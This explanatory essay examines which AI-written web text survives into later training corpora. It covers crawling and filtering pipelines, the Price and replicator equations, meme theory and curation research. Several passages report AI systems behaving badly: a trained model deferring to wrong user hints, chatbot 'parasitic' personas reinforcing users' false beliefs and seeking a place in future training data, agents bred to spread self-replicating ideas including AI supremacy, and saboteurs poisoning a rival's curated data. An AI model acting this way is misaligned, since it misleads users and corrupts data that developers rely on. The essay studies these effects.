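# Which AI-written text survives into later training data, and what traits that favours

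## How AI-written text reaches a later model's training data

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), many billions of times over, in a very large body of text called its training corpus. Developers train it in two stages: pretraining, on a corpus that comes mostly from the public web, and post-training, which shapes how the model behaves towards its users. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people have been publishing model-written text on the web, where developers collect text for later corpora. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) describes the resulting loop, in which models write drafts, people choose what to publish, automated systems rank, filter and remove duplicates, and later models learn from what remains. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found that 10% of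 a random sample of 10,000 English-language web pages from July 2026 already showed significant signs of AI authorship, though the detection software it used mistakes some human-written pages for AI-written ones and misses some AI-written pages.

A selection step is any point on the way to a corpus where people or programs keep, copy or weight some texts more than others. If the texts that drop out differ on average from those that stay, the corpus will differ from what the chatbots originally wrote. It may differ in any trait, meaning a measurable property of a text, such as its style, accuracy, emotional tone or the behaviour it shows. Nobody designed the whole chain of steps, so there is no plan that specifies which traits it favours, or whether truth and safety are among them.

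### From the chat window to the training mix

Suppose a gardener asks a chatbot why her tomato leaves are turning yellow. She reads the answer and waters the plants less. The answer reaches the public web only if she posts it there, perhaps to help another gardener on a forum or to fill a page on a site that earns money from advertising.

Forum readers then quote the answer, link to it or scroll past, because they want healthy tomatoes or some conversation. A search engine ranks the page high or low because its operator wants searchers to find something useful and come back. The readers and the operator needn't be thinking about language models.

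Next, a crawler, a program that follows links across the web, stores the pages it finds. The best-known public collection belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 to give web-scale data to researchers who couldn't afford their own crawler. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, typically of more than two billion pages, which anyone can download free. Its crawler gives priority to pages near the core of the web's network of links and avoids sites whose owners have asked it to, so the owner of the gardening forum can also keep its pages out of the archive. Filtered versions of this archive supplied more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also run their own crawlers (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*).

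The people who build training corpora then select from the archive, and most say little about how they do it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an open language model, is an exception that describes the whole process from archive to training mix. The developers began with 104 crawls. To cut the archive to a usable size and remove junk, they dropped pages on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases, and pages that weren't in English.

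The Olmo developers then removed duplicates, since training repeatedly on the same text wastes computing power. If four websites had copied the tomato answer with different headers and footers, only the version with the latest crawl date would remain. Penedo and colleagues, who built the FineWeb corpus at the company Hugging Face, instead kept one copy at random. Finally, the Olmo developers sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 bands by the score of a quality classifier (a small model that rates pages). This let them decide how much of each group to include in the mix.

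| Stage in *Olmo 3* | Web documents left, in billions | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the 104 crawls | 252.6 | |
| After rules on source, length, symbols, repetition, spam and language | 38.8 | 15% |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 | 33% |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 | 77% |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 | 99% |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 | 33% |

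The shares in the right-hand column multiply to a little over 1%, or about one document in 80. A carefully written English page had better odds, because the crawls contain many repeated pages and a great deal of text in other languages. Over the whole route, a text's chance of reaching the corpus is likewise the chance that somebody posts it, times the chance that a crawler collects it once posted, times the chance that it passes the filters once collected, and so on.

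Small preferences matter because they compound across steps. If texts with a certain trait did 20% better than other texts at each of six steps, their final advantage would be 1.2⁶, or nearly threefold. Opposite preferences at some of the steps would cancel some or all of that advantage.

The product is only a rough guide, because the steps depend on one another. For example, a page with many links to it tends to rank higher in search results and is also more likely to be crawled. A crawler may also collect a page that no one has read, so a text does not always need to be selected by readers or search engines first. Some steps also add copies of texts instead of removing them. The Olmo developers' pool held 34 billion tokens from mathematical web pages, but their training mix held 152 billion because they repeated those pages several times.

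### Selection, transmission and luck

A trait can become more common between the start of the route and the end for quite different reasons. An equation by the evolutionary theorist George Price separates them, and Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it in a few lines from definitions alone. For texts it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

- z is the trait value of one text. For a yes-or-no trait it is 1 if the text has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, so the average, z̄, is the share of texts that have it.
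- Δz̄ is the change in that average from the starting texts to the copies at the end.
- w is the number of copies that a text leaves at the end (biologists call this its fitness), and w̄ is the average of w over all the starting texts.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z: the average of w times z, minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive when texts with the trait leave more copies than texts without it.
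- Δz is the difference in trait value between a text and its copy.
- E stands for the average over all the starting texts.

The covariance part is the selection term. Selection here means a change in how common a trait is because texts with that trait survive or multiply more. The other part, the transmission term, measures changes that happen during copying. Copiers show a transmission bias when they tend to alter a trait in one direction.

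Suppose 20 of 100 chatbot answers are catchy, meaning that readers tend to notice, remember and share them, whether or not they are true. If 30% of the catchy answers and 10% of the others survive, 6 catchy answers and 8 plain ones remain, so the catchy share rises from 20% to 6 in 14, or 43%. In the equation, w is 1 for each of the 14 survivors and 0 for the rest, so w̄ is 0.14. The average of w times z is 0.06, since only the 6 catchy survivors count towards it. The covariance is then 0.06 − 0.14 × 0.20 = 0.032, and dividing by 0.14 gives a selection term of +0.229.

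Now suppose somebody rewrites the survivors on the way, and two of the six catchy ones come out flat. Δz is −1 for those two. The average of wΔz is −0.02, and dividing by 0.14 gives a transmission term of −0.143. The catchy share ends at 0.20 + 0.229 − 0.143, which is 4 in 14, or 29%. Catchy texts were three times as likely to survive, but someone who saw only the starting and final shares would infer only a mild preference for them, because the rewriting hid most of the effect.

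The two terms can oppose each other so strongly that a trait moves in the opposite direction from the one selection favours. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) shows this with a simulation of 1,000 singers who pass on songs over 20 generations. In one version, learners prefer teachers with simple songs. In another, they choose teachers at random but forget details and fill the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, they prefer teachers with the most elaborate songs, but simplify what they learn by more than this preference can offset. The average song gets simpler in all three versions, and at almost the same rate. So if the web became catchier year by year, that alone would not tell us whether readers and filters were keeping catchy text or whether people and models were making text catchier as they rewrote it. We would also need to know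 which texts were copied and how they changed when copied.

Critics have complained that the equation is empty, and Gardner grants that it predicts nothing. Some compare it to a footballer who plans to win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to hear exactly that, and that the equation provides a definition of selection that also applies to things other than organisms. That definition is useful enough for studying how text reaches a corpus, because it specifies what one would have to count.

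Chance alone can produce the same change. Suppose catchy answers had no advantage and 14 of the 100 survived at random. We would expect two or three of the survivors to be catchy, but about three times in ten there would be four or more, and four in 14 is again 29%. A change that comes from chance in sampling, rather than from the trait, is called drift. If w counts the copies that texts actually left, the covariance includes drift. Gardner explains that the remedy is to use each text's expected number of copies instead.

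In a corpus of billions of documents, chance barely changes the share of a common trait, but it can eliminate a rare one. Riis considers a model that learns from a corpus and then generates a new batch of M words. A word with frequency p is missing from the whole batch with probability (1 − p)^M. If the word makes up one in a million of the old corpus and the batch is a million words long, that probability is about 37%. For a word ten times as common, it is less than one in 20,000. A rare word's expected frequency stays the same from one batch to the next, but a simple model cannot bring the word back once it is missing from its training data. Riis ran this loop for ten rounds on the fiction of Arthur Conan Doyle, using a model that predicts each word from the two before it. Rare word sequences vanished and the prose grew more generic. Riis notes that this is a toy model, and modern language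 models work differently, but the sampling argument still applies to any model that has to learn rare forms from a finite sample.

### Selection with and without a plan

In the 1861 text of *On the Origin of Species*, reproduced by Darwin Online, Darwin contrasts methodical selection, in which breeders set out to make a new strain, with unconscious selection. His example of unconscious selection is a man who keeps pointers, tries to get good dogs, and breeds from his best ones. The man doesn't intend to change the breed, but over centuries he and others like him change it.

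People early in the route, such as those who wanted help with tomatoes, don't plan how their choices will affect a training corpus. If anything, they have less of a plan than the owner of the pointers, who at least wanted good pointers. Developers at the other end choose deliberately. The Olmo developers, for example, decided that web pages should supply about 76% of the tokens, academic PDFs 14% and code 7%.

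Developers design filters for a specific purpose, but the filters also favour traits the developers weren't aiming for. Penedo and colleagues made most of their filtering decisions by experiment. They trained small models that differed only in their data, tested them on a fixed set of benchmarks (standard tests of knowledge and reasoning), and kept the filters that raised the average score. One of these filters drops any page on which 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation. It presumably also removes many lists and poems, regardless of their quality.

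FineWeb-Edu is a subset of the FineWeb web dataset, filtered for educational value. A language model scored sample pages, and a classifier trained on those scores cut the dataset from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Models trained on the filtered text scored higher on knowledge benchmarks, as intended. As a side effect, education, history and politics made up a larger share of the text, and business, law, entertainment and travel a smaller one.

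Filtering can also lower the quality of the data. When the same developers removed near-copies across all their crawls at once, starting from the newest, this removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls. In one crawl from 2013, the 10% that remained was worse than the text they had removed, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords.

Planned selection can include unplanned selection. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, a score based on readers' votes. OpenAI set the threshold, but Reddit users' votes determined which pages met it. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered Common Crawl with a classifier trained on those pages, along with Wikipedia and books. Some of the examples of good text used to train *Olmo 3*'s quality classifier came from collections of chatbot conversations, so earlier chatbots' style may have similarly influenced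 what it selected.

Darwin warned that anyone who selects for one peculiarity will almost certainly change other parts of the animal unintentionally, because traits are correlated. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) quotes this warning and makes it precise for language models by showing that the Price equation holds for a model in training, with the change in each output's probability in place of fitness (w). Its experiment rewarded a small model only for correct answers to multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each of which came with a hint from a supposed user. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. Deference had been rewarded often enough to increase along with correctness, and the equation's selection term closely tracked the increase.

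That experiment used reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model gets rewards for its outputs, on a model with half a billion parameters. It didn't test web filters, but the algebra requires only a correlation between a trait and survival, which a web filter can produce as well as a reward can. None of the filtering rules that *Olmo 3* lists for web pages checks whether the claims on a page are correct, so accurate pages will survive this stage more often than inaccurate ones only if accuracy correlates with something the filters do measure.

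## The view that the catchiest text wins

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins suggested that tunes, catchphrases and ideas spread from brain to brain somewhat as genes spread from body to body. He called such a unit of culture a meme and treated both genes and memes as replicators, which are things that exist in copies and whose nature affects how many copies there are.

Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001), in *Emotional Selection in Memes*, recall one of Dawkins's examples, a chain letter that threatens doom to anyone who fails to copy it. The threat is empty and copying the letter does the reader no good, but the letter spreads because it frightens some readers into sending it on. Heath and colleagues contrast Dawkins's account with the "marketplace of ideas", which they trace to a 1919 opinion by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. Both men supposed that ideas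 compete, but Holmes took success in the competition as the best test of truth, whereas Dawkins thought that ideas succeed by being good at spreading. On Dawkins's view, being true or benefiting the people who hold it helps an idea only if that makes people more likely to pass it on.

This view doesn't imply that false text usually wins. Advice about yellow tomato leaves may spread because it works and gardeners tell their neighbours. But alarming advice that doesn't work may spread just as far, and on this view the sound advice isn't guaranteed to spread further.

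Dawkins's memes depended on human brains to copy them. The psychologist Susan Blackmore later argued, in *The Third Replicator* (2010), that machines could do the copying instead. She counted genes as the first replicator and memes as the second, and said a third would exist once machines copied information, varied it and selected among the variants without human help. The process by which chatbot answers enter training data partly fits this description. Models write the variants, and crawlers and filters do much of the copying and selecting, but people still decide which answers to post. This does not settle whether AI-written text meets the stricter formal criteria for a replicator.

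### Evidence from urban legends

People tell urban legends as true, although many are false, so legends are a good test of whether stories succeed by being true or by being catchy. Heath and colleagues concentrated on disgust because people have no obvious reason to spread a disgusting story, and because psychologists had already listed what reliably disgusts people, such as eating something contaminated.

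The first study used 76 legends with disgusting elements and 36 others. Sixty-three students rated some of these on seven-point scales for the emotions they aroused, how plausible they seemed and how willing the student would be to pass them on. When the analysis included only the emotions, disgust made no clear difference to that willingness. When it also included plausibility, practical value and the quality of the storytelling, students were more willing to pass on the more disgusting stories. Plausibility also helped, with a slightly larger weight in the analysis than disgust (0.34 against 0.27).

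Disgusting legends might differ from others in some way that the ratings missed, so the second study used three versions of each of 12 legends, varying how disgusting they were. In the mildest version of one story, a man smells something odd and spots a dead rat in his soda before drinking any. In the middle version he drinks the soda, and in the worst he also swallows pieces of the rat. Each of 42 students read all 12 stories at one level of disgust. Willingness to pass a story on was 0.71 points higher for the worst versions than for the mildest, but hardly higher for the middle versions than for the mildest. The students also found the worst versions the least plausible. They were still more willing to pass on plausible stories, but here the effect of disgust outweighed that of plausibility.

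The first two studies measured what people said they would do, but in the third the researchers looked for signs of actual spread. They counted how many of seven kinds of disgusting element each of the 76 legends contained, without knowing how widely the legend had spread. They then compared the counts with how many of ten urban-legend websites listed each legend. Each additional element raised a legend's chance of appearing on a further site by about 20%. Plausibility had no significant effect this time.

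The websites collected and debunked popular legends, so a listing is only an indirect sign of popularity. All 76 legends were at least somewhat disgusting, and Heath and colleagues acknowledge they can't say whether disgusting legends do better than other kinds. Still, a feature of the stories predicted their spread when their plausibility did not.

Other emotions may have a similar effect. Stubbersfield had 120 people read and recall legends in chains of three, so that each person's version became the next person's text. The chains preserved emotional legends more accurately than unemotional ones, whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant. Evidence on other features is weaker. *Serial killers, spiders and cybersex* (Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn, 2015) studied legends that carry information about social life or about survival. One study with 30 participants found no significant difference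 in which types people chose to read or pass on, but a study that small could easily have missed a modest preference.

### From memes to AI

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied evolutionary reasoning to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). AI systems vary, developers base new systems on old ones, and customers adopt some systems more than others. He argued that competing companies and armies will tend to adopt whatever systems help them win, even ones that deceive people or gather power for themselves. Selection could then favour selfish systems that nobody set out to build. His argument concerns whole AI systems rather than which texts survive, but it shares the memetic premise that a trait can become common because it leads to more copies, whether or not it is good for people.

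Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, comes closer to the loop through training data. Sahoo uses the term memetic capture for a process in which AI systems take over the making, selecting and passing on of culture until culture no longer mainly serves people, and people can no longer tell that this has happened. Three things drive it:

- Speed: AI systems produce and test variations much faster than people do, which leaves societies little time to learn to resist harmful ones.
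- Bias: the training data over-represents some languages, regions and groups, so the output does too.
- Feedback: the output becomes training data for later models, and no step guarantees that a person has checked it. Sahoo's example is Sydney, the volatile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023.

Sahoo also suggests that catchy but harmful ideas may have done less damage in the past because they tended to disappear along with the communities they ruined. This protection was always weak, and it would be weaker if machines did the copying, since a program can keep copying a text no matter how badly its readers fare.

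Sahoo's argument is conceptual, and even if it is right about the loop, it doesn't show that the catchiest text wins. A model that over-represents one group's language makes that language more common by producing more of it, even if no reader prefers it. The memetic view requires that catchy texts leave more copies than other texts.

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes Reddit users who had begun to post long mystical texts by chatbot characters they believed they had awakened. Lopez found them by searching through hundreds of accounts or more by hand. Most cases involved OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the number of cases rose sharply in April 2025. Many of these users also shared prompts meant to bring out similar characters in other people's chats, and some wanted their texts to reach the training data of future models. Lopez called the characters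 parasitic when they harmed their users, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. Because Lopez went looking for such accounts, the cases can't show whether these texts spread further than ordinary chatbot output.

One commenter, nostalgebraist, objected that Lopez had left out what the users believed, and compared this to describing Christianity as text that infects people and makes them put up large buildings, without mentioning that Christians think it is true. Users who thought they were helping a conscious being in distress had an ordinary reason to post its writings. Another commenter, who found the focus on copying refreshing, replied that the variants that spread best would claim to be conscious whether or not they were. nostalgebraist answered that this prediction depends on a view about what people tend to believe and do. The two positions are compatible, since people can spread a claim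 because they believe it even when its truth has no effect on its spread.

Lopez's own evidence is a bigger problem for the memetic reading. Some users were upset to find that other people had posted insights the users had thought were private, and Lopez concluded that the main themes had mostly arisen independently. If so, the texts resembled one another because similar models had written them, and copying explains less of the resemblance. A commenter compared the shared prompts to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion passes on very little information, because the nearby proteins could already misfold in that way.

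*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, tries to derive predictions from the comparison with parasites. It treats the underlying pattern of information as the parasite and the chatbot character as something like a symptom, so a friendly character could belong to a harmful pattern. Biological parasites that need a living host for a long time tend to do less harm than those that can spread without one. By analogy, a text that spreads through a long relationship with one user should do that user limited harm. A text that reaches later models through training data needs a person only until someone uploads it, so selection would do little to limit the harm. The essay also predicts that distinct strains will appear, each suited to a different way of spreading, and accepts that a phenomenon that still looks uniform in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection.

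### Evolving catchy messages in the laboratory

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) deliberately bred catchy messages using AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, keep files and send messages. In one set-up, six agents shared a coding project. The researchers instructed one agent to hold and spread an idea, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI over humans, and allowed it only to message the others.

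To find instructions that worked, the experimenters had another language model, Kimi K2.5, rewrite a pool of candidates. They tested how well each candidate spread, kept the best and repeated the process, typically for nine rounds. Because they deliberately selected for spread, the results aren't direct evidence of which texts win on the web. At the end of each trial, a language model read every agent's private notes and scored them from 0 to 3 for how strongly they promoted the idea. Only agents that scored 3 counted as infected.

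In a second set-up, agents met in pairs and kept no memory of the conversation afterwards, so an idea could survive only in the files they saved. The researchers followed some ideas through ten meetings. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones in both set-ups. In the second, a short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped infection almost completely.

In some of the chains, the share of infected agents held steady while the original idea was lost, which fits the memetic view well. One message began by promoting American dominance and ended up describing the agents' dependence on Linux computers. Another kept its call to form a chain of minds but lost its stance on AI rights. The messages that kept their content often included an instruction to copy them word for word. Dawkins had named accurate copying as one of the traits that make a replicator successful.

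The evolved messages also had a recognisable style, with frequent mentions of resonance, echoes, persistence, consciousness and an inevitable convergence. To test whether this style made the messages catchy to language models, Papadopoulos and colleagues compared the successful messages with new ones by Kimi K2.5 that had not been through selection.

| Theme in *Mind Viruses* | Unselected messages | Evolved messages |
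|---|---|---|
| Consciousness and persistence | 96% | 99% |
| Protocols | 85% | 93% |
| Science-fiction "nodes" | 86% | 79% |
| Fake technical language | 36% | 45% |
| Resonance | 29% | 22% |
| Convergence | 50% | 14% |

Most themes were about as common before selection as after it, and convergence was much rarer afterwards. So the style came largely from the tendencies of the model that wrote the messages. The wording of the request mattered too. When the researchers removed phrases that hinted at memory loss and similar ideas, consciousness and persistence appeared in only 53% of the unselected messages. The themes did give some advantage, since messages stripped of them spread less well on average, especially harmful messages, though a few spread well without them.

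When the researchers moved the experiment to a mock social network, the same method failed to produce a message that spread. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, they found several attempts at self-spreading messages but none that was very successful. They tracked ideas through conversations and files but didn't train a new model on the results, which is the step that would matter for a corpus.

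### Measuring catchiness before the text spreads

nostalgebraist's complaint about prediction resembles an old objection to memetics. If "catchy" just means "whatever spread", then the catchiest text wins by definition, and no observation could count against the claim. The way out is to measure catchiness first and count copies afterwards. Heath and colleagues did this in their third study, where they scored the legends for disgusting elements without knowing how many websites listed them. Their first two studies are less useful here, because asking people whether they would pass a story on comes close to measuring the very thing that catchiness should predict.

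A researcher could collect many chatbot answers to the same questions before anyone decides whether to post them. Raters who don't know what later happens to the answers would score how surprising and emotional each one is, and say what they remember of it a day later. They could also score five features that Stubbersfield, Flynn and Tehrani (2017) review as bearing on how well stories spread: information about survival, information about other people, emotional force, a slight clash with common sense, and agreement with stereotypes. The researcher would then record which answers people posted, which ones readers quoted, and which ones crawlers collected and filters kept.

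The comparison would have to be between answers of similar length, accuracy and usefulness, since a surprising answer may also be a helpful one. It would also have to treat each selection step separately, because disgusting content has no emotional effect on a program that removes duplicates, and the same message can affect language models very differently. In the *Mind Viruses* experiments, messages that spread well among Gemini 3 Flash agents failed completely with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The view would be wrong about a given step if catchiness scores did not predict which answers survived it, or if they stopped doing so once the researcher allowed for accuracy and usefulness.

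## The view that readers and filters keep the better text

People don't publish everything that chatbots write for them. A gardener might ask about her tomatoes three times and post only the answer that seems most sensible. AI-written text on the web has therefore already been selected once, and readers, search engines and filters then select from it again. On the curation view, this selection improves the training data for later models, because people mostly keep text that is clear, useful and correct.

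The image generator Midjourney is a simple example. It shows users four versions of a picture and lets them request a larger copy of their favourite. JourneyDB, a dataset of AI-made pictures, includes only those that users enlarged. Training each generation of a model partly or wholly on the output of earlier ones is called a self-consuming loop. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens in such a loop when developers train each new model on the outputs that people picked from the one before.

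### From one choice to many rounds

In their set-up, a person sees K candidate texts, drawn at random from the model's output, and picks one. Each text has a score r for how much it appeals to that person, and the probability of picking it is proportional to e^r (e is about 2.718). If one text's r is 0.405 higher than another's, the person is 1.5 times as likely to pick it.

Let p(x) be the share of text x in the model's output. On average, x turns up K · p(x) times among the K candidates. Each time, the person picks it with a probability of e^{r(x)} divided by the sum of e^r over all the candidates. When K is large, that sum is close to K · E(e^r), where E(e^r) is the average of e^r over the model's whole output. Multiply the two, and K cancels. With enough data and capacity, a model trained on the picked texts will produce them in the same proportions, so

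p_next(x) = p(x) · e^{r(x)} / E(e^r)

This is the discrete-time replicator equation from evolutionary theory, in which a type's share of the next generation is its current share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. Here, fitness is e^r. The formula also holds if people see one text at a time and post it with probability proportional to e^r. It assumes that the next model copies the chosen texts without changing them, so it describes selection alone (the transmission term of the Price equation is zero).

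Suppose 1% of a model's texts have some trait, and people are 1.5 times as likely to pick a text that has it. The odds of the trait start at 1 to 99, and each new generation of models multiplies them by 1.5. The trait appears in 7% of texts after five generations, 37% after ten and 97% after twenty. Ten generations could take years.

The effect is weaker when people have fewer texts to choose from, because choosing among K texts can make a text at most K times as common in one round. With the same preference, the trait would reach about 15% after ten rounds if people chose among four texts, and 6% if they chose between two.

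Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises every round, as long as some texts appeal more than others. The rise is at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of e^r, divided by the maximum possible value of e^r. The variance measures how much the texts differ in appeal, and if they don't differ, the choosers have no basis for selection. In the example, the variance is largest when half the texts have the trait, so the share of texts with the trait changes slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again.

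Over endless rounds, the average appeal of the texts approaches its highest possible value and the variance in appeal shrinks to zero. Only the most appealing texts remain, in the same proportions to one another as at the start. So the loop reduces variety and can't produce anything better than the best text the first model could write. Even a slight preference for short answers would eventually eliminate the long ones.

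Developers do something similar on purpose during post-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward a model for outputs that people prefer and penalise it for straying from its original behaviour. Ferbach and colleagues show that, when each choice is made from many candidates, t rounds of curation have the same result as one such training run with a penalty of weight 1/t. But a company can choose and instruct its raters, whereas anyone who posts chatbot text on the web helps determine the reward r.

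They tested the theory on images rather than text, using small pictures in ten classes, such as planes and cats, and an image classifier in place of human choosers. When they set the classifier to favour planes, the model's output collapsed towards planes within ten rounds. In another test, they favoured any picture that the classifier could label with confidence, whatever its class. The classes still grew increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some than others.

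### What human-written text changes

Real training corpora also contain a lot of human-written text. Suppose 1% of this text has the trait from the example, and developers add new human-written text in every round. With this text included, the same equation gives the following long-run shares.

| Curated AI text in each round's training data | Texts with the trait in the long run |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% |
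| 50% | 1.9% |
| 75% | 27% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 100% | nearly all |

The jump between the second and third rows occurs because the curated share of the data passes two thirds. While the trait is rare, choosers multiply it by about 1.5 in the curated part. If that part is less than two thirds of the data, 1.5 times its share is less than 1, so the trait persists only because the human-written text keeps supplying it. Above two thirds, the trait can grow without that supply.

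Ferbach and colleagues prove more general versions of both effects. When the first model matches the human data, mixing in curated output raises the average of e^r above its level in that data. The mixture also stays close to the human data if curated output makes up less than 1/K of it, where K is the number of candidates per choice. For example, with four candidates and 10% curated output, no text can ever become more than 1.5 times as common as it was in the human data. In their picture experiment, a mixture with two thirds real pictures kept the ten classes about even, and average appeal still rose.

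Human-written text therefore limits the effect of good and bad preferences alike. It would stop an annoying stylistic habit from taking over, but it would also limit how much the choosers could improve on what people had written. These results assume that developers have a fixed supply of purely human data. A corpus built from recent web pages may not meet this assumption, since AI-written text can be counted as human.

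### Choosers who disagree or change their minds

The basic model gives every chooser the same r. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, asked what happens if some choosers want something else. They imagined a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. Let m be the share of choosers who are saboteurs and s(x) the score by which they choose. With many candidates, their formula for the next model implies that the honest users' average e^r changes by

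(1 − m) · Var(e^r)/E(e^r) + m · Cov(e^r, e^s)/E(e^s)

The honest users supply the first term, which is positive whenever some texts appeal to them more than others. The saboteurs supply the second, and its sign depends on whether they like the same texts as the honest users. If their choices are unrelated to the honest users' tastes, the covariance is zero, and the average still improves, but more slowly. The average falls only if the saboteurs are numerous enough, and their tastes opposed enough, to outweigh the first term.

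Wei and Zhang tried this on the same kind of small pictures, with imaginary users who liked planes best. An algorithm picked 20% of the users' comparisons between pictures and reversed the preferences in them. The model then produced mostly the classes that users liked least. When the researchers reversed comparisons at random instead, the model still produced a fair share of the favourites, although the results varied a lot between runs. Adding real pictures brought the output closer to the real mixture of classes, but it didn't restore the users' preferences.

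This can matter even if nobody intends sabotage. The owner of an advertising site, for example, might post whatever keeps visitors clicking. Whether that helps or harms readers again depends on the covariance between what makes people click and what serves them.

People who read a lot of chatbot prose may also come to prefer it. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' preferences drift each round towards whatever the model was producing. If developers trained only on curated output, any option with a large enough early lead eventually replaced all the others. In one test with pictures, users started out preferring planes, and the share of planes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in twenty rounds. When users started out preferring cats, cats took over instead. When 90% of the training pictures were real, the classes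 stayed close to even from either starting point.

The accompanying proof guarantees a single outcome only if curated output makes up less than a sixth of the data when choosers are almost indifferent, or a much smaller share when they are choosy. The test with 90% real pictures went well beyond what the proof covers. But the dependence on starting points is a problem for the curation view. A style could win because an early model happened to write that way and readers got used to it, rather than because it was better by their original standards.

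Models can also learn from one another's output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two such models, each with its own users. In a numerical simulation with strong links between the two, giving the first model more curated data made it suit its own users better but made the second model worse for its users. Curation that improves one company's model therefore may not improve the text that everyone's models learn from.

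### Checking whether answers are right

The curation view is strongest when readers and filters check accuracy directly instead of choosing text that appeals to them. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) examines whether such checking prevents model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy that can follow when developers repeatedly train models on model output. It focuses mainly on verifiers that make mistakes.

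In their theory, a model sorts items into two classes and gets a fraction p of them wrong. A verifier keeps a fraction φ of the right answers and a fraction ψ of the wrong ones, and a new model learns from what it keeps. For every 100 answers, that leaves 100(1 − p)φ right ones and 100pψ wrong ones. The right ones are in the majority if p is below

p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data, the new model becomes perfectly accurate if p, the share of wrong answers, is below p*, and learns the exact opposite of the truth if p is above it. Without a verifier, right and wrong answers are kept at the same rate (φ = ψ), and the threshold p* is 50%. A verifier that keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raises it to 75%, so even a mediocre check can make mostly wrong data usable. The switch is this abrupt only in the idealised problem, and accuracy changed more gradually in simulations with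 limited data.

Feng and colleagues then trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to calculate eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe a matrix. After 200,000 examples, it got about 20% of new problems right to within 1%. When it produced 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was right for 60% of the problems. But the candidate it rated most probable was right for only 19%, so its ratings often failed to pick out a correct answer it had produced.

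New networks trained on up to 10 million of the original network's unchecked answers did worse than the original. With a perfect check, the new networks' accuracy was nearly double that. The researchers also tried verifiers that kept every right answer but let some wrong ones through. With the largest datasets, new networks began to beat the original at a p* of about 0.65, meaning the verifier had to reject only a little under half of the wrong answers.

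Their other experiment used news summaries, which have no simple test of correctness. They trained the language model Llama-2 on an eighth of a large collection of articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles and trained new models on selections of its summaries. A model trained on the eighth that shared the most words with the professional summaries outperformed one trained on the entire professional set. Llama-2 was better at selecting from its own summaries than Llama-3, a later model that wrote better summaries but selected no better than chance.

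So a better writer isn't necessarily a better judge, which matters for developers who use language models to train their quality filters. The experiment also scored summaries by their overlap with a professional's wording, so a summary could score well and still contain a false statement.

### What the choosers reward

The replicator equation applies whatever r rewards and whatever people's reasons for choosing, so "better" in these proofs means only "more appealing to whoever chooses". If people choose the most charming answers, charm becomes more common under the same equation, and the curation view becomes the view that the catchiest text wins.

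Ferbach and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on who does the choosing. They cite a set of human ratings of AI-made pictures that was used to help select images for a large training dataset. The creators of the ratings warned that the raters were mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic backgrounds. The paper leaves the effect of different reward functions r for later work, and its experiments do not measure what people reward when they choose text.

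Even people who value truth can make errors more common through their choices. Suppose the right answer about the tomatoes is dull, so that a model gives 90% dull, correct answers and 10% lively, wrong ones. Being correct makes an answer 1.2 times as likely to be chosen, and being lively makes it 1.5 times as likely. Each round then multiplies the odds of a lively, wrong answer by 1.5/1.2, or 1.25, and after ten rounds about half of all answers are wrong. Correct answers can become more common under these preferences only if the model sometimes makes them as lively as the wrong ones. A lively, correct answer would be favoured by a factor of 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8 and would eventually displace both other kinds.

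The best reply in defence of the curation view is that some choosers find out whether a text is right. An editor may look up a claim before printing it. A programmer can run code through a compiler and a set of tests, which Feng and colleagues count as natural verifiers, along with known solutions in mathematics. A gardener who follows bad advice may lose her plants, which gives her a good reason not to recommend it. For all these people, r depends partly on whether the text is right, because errors have consequences for them.

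This reply is more convincing for code, because the programmer can find the mistake before sharing it. It is weaker when the person who chooses the text can't see the error yet or isn't harmed by it. The gardener who posts an answer on the day she gets it won't know for weeks whether it worked, and the owner of an advertising site may earn money from the page before any reader has tested the advice.

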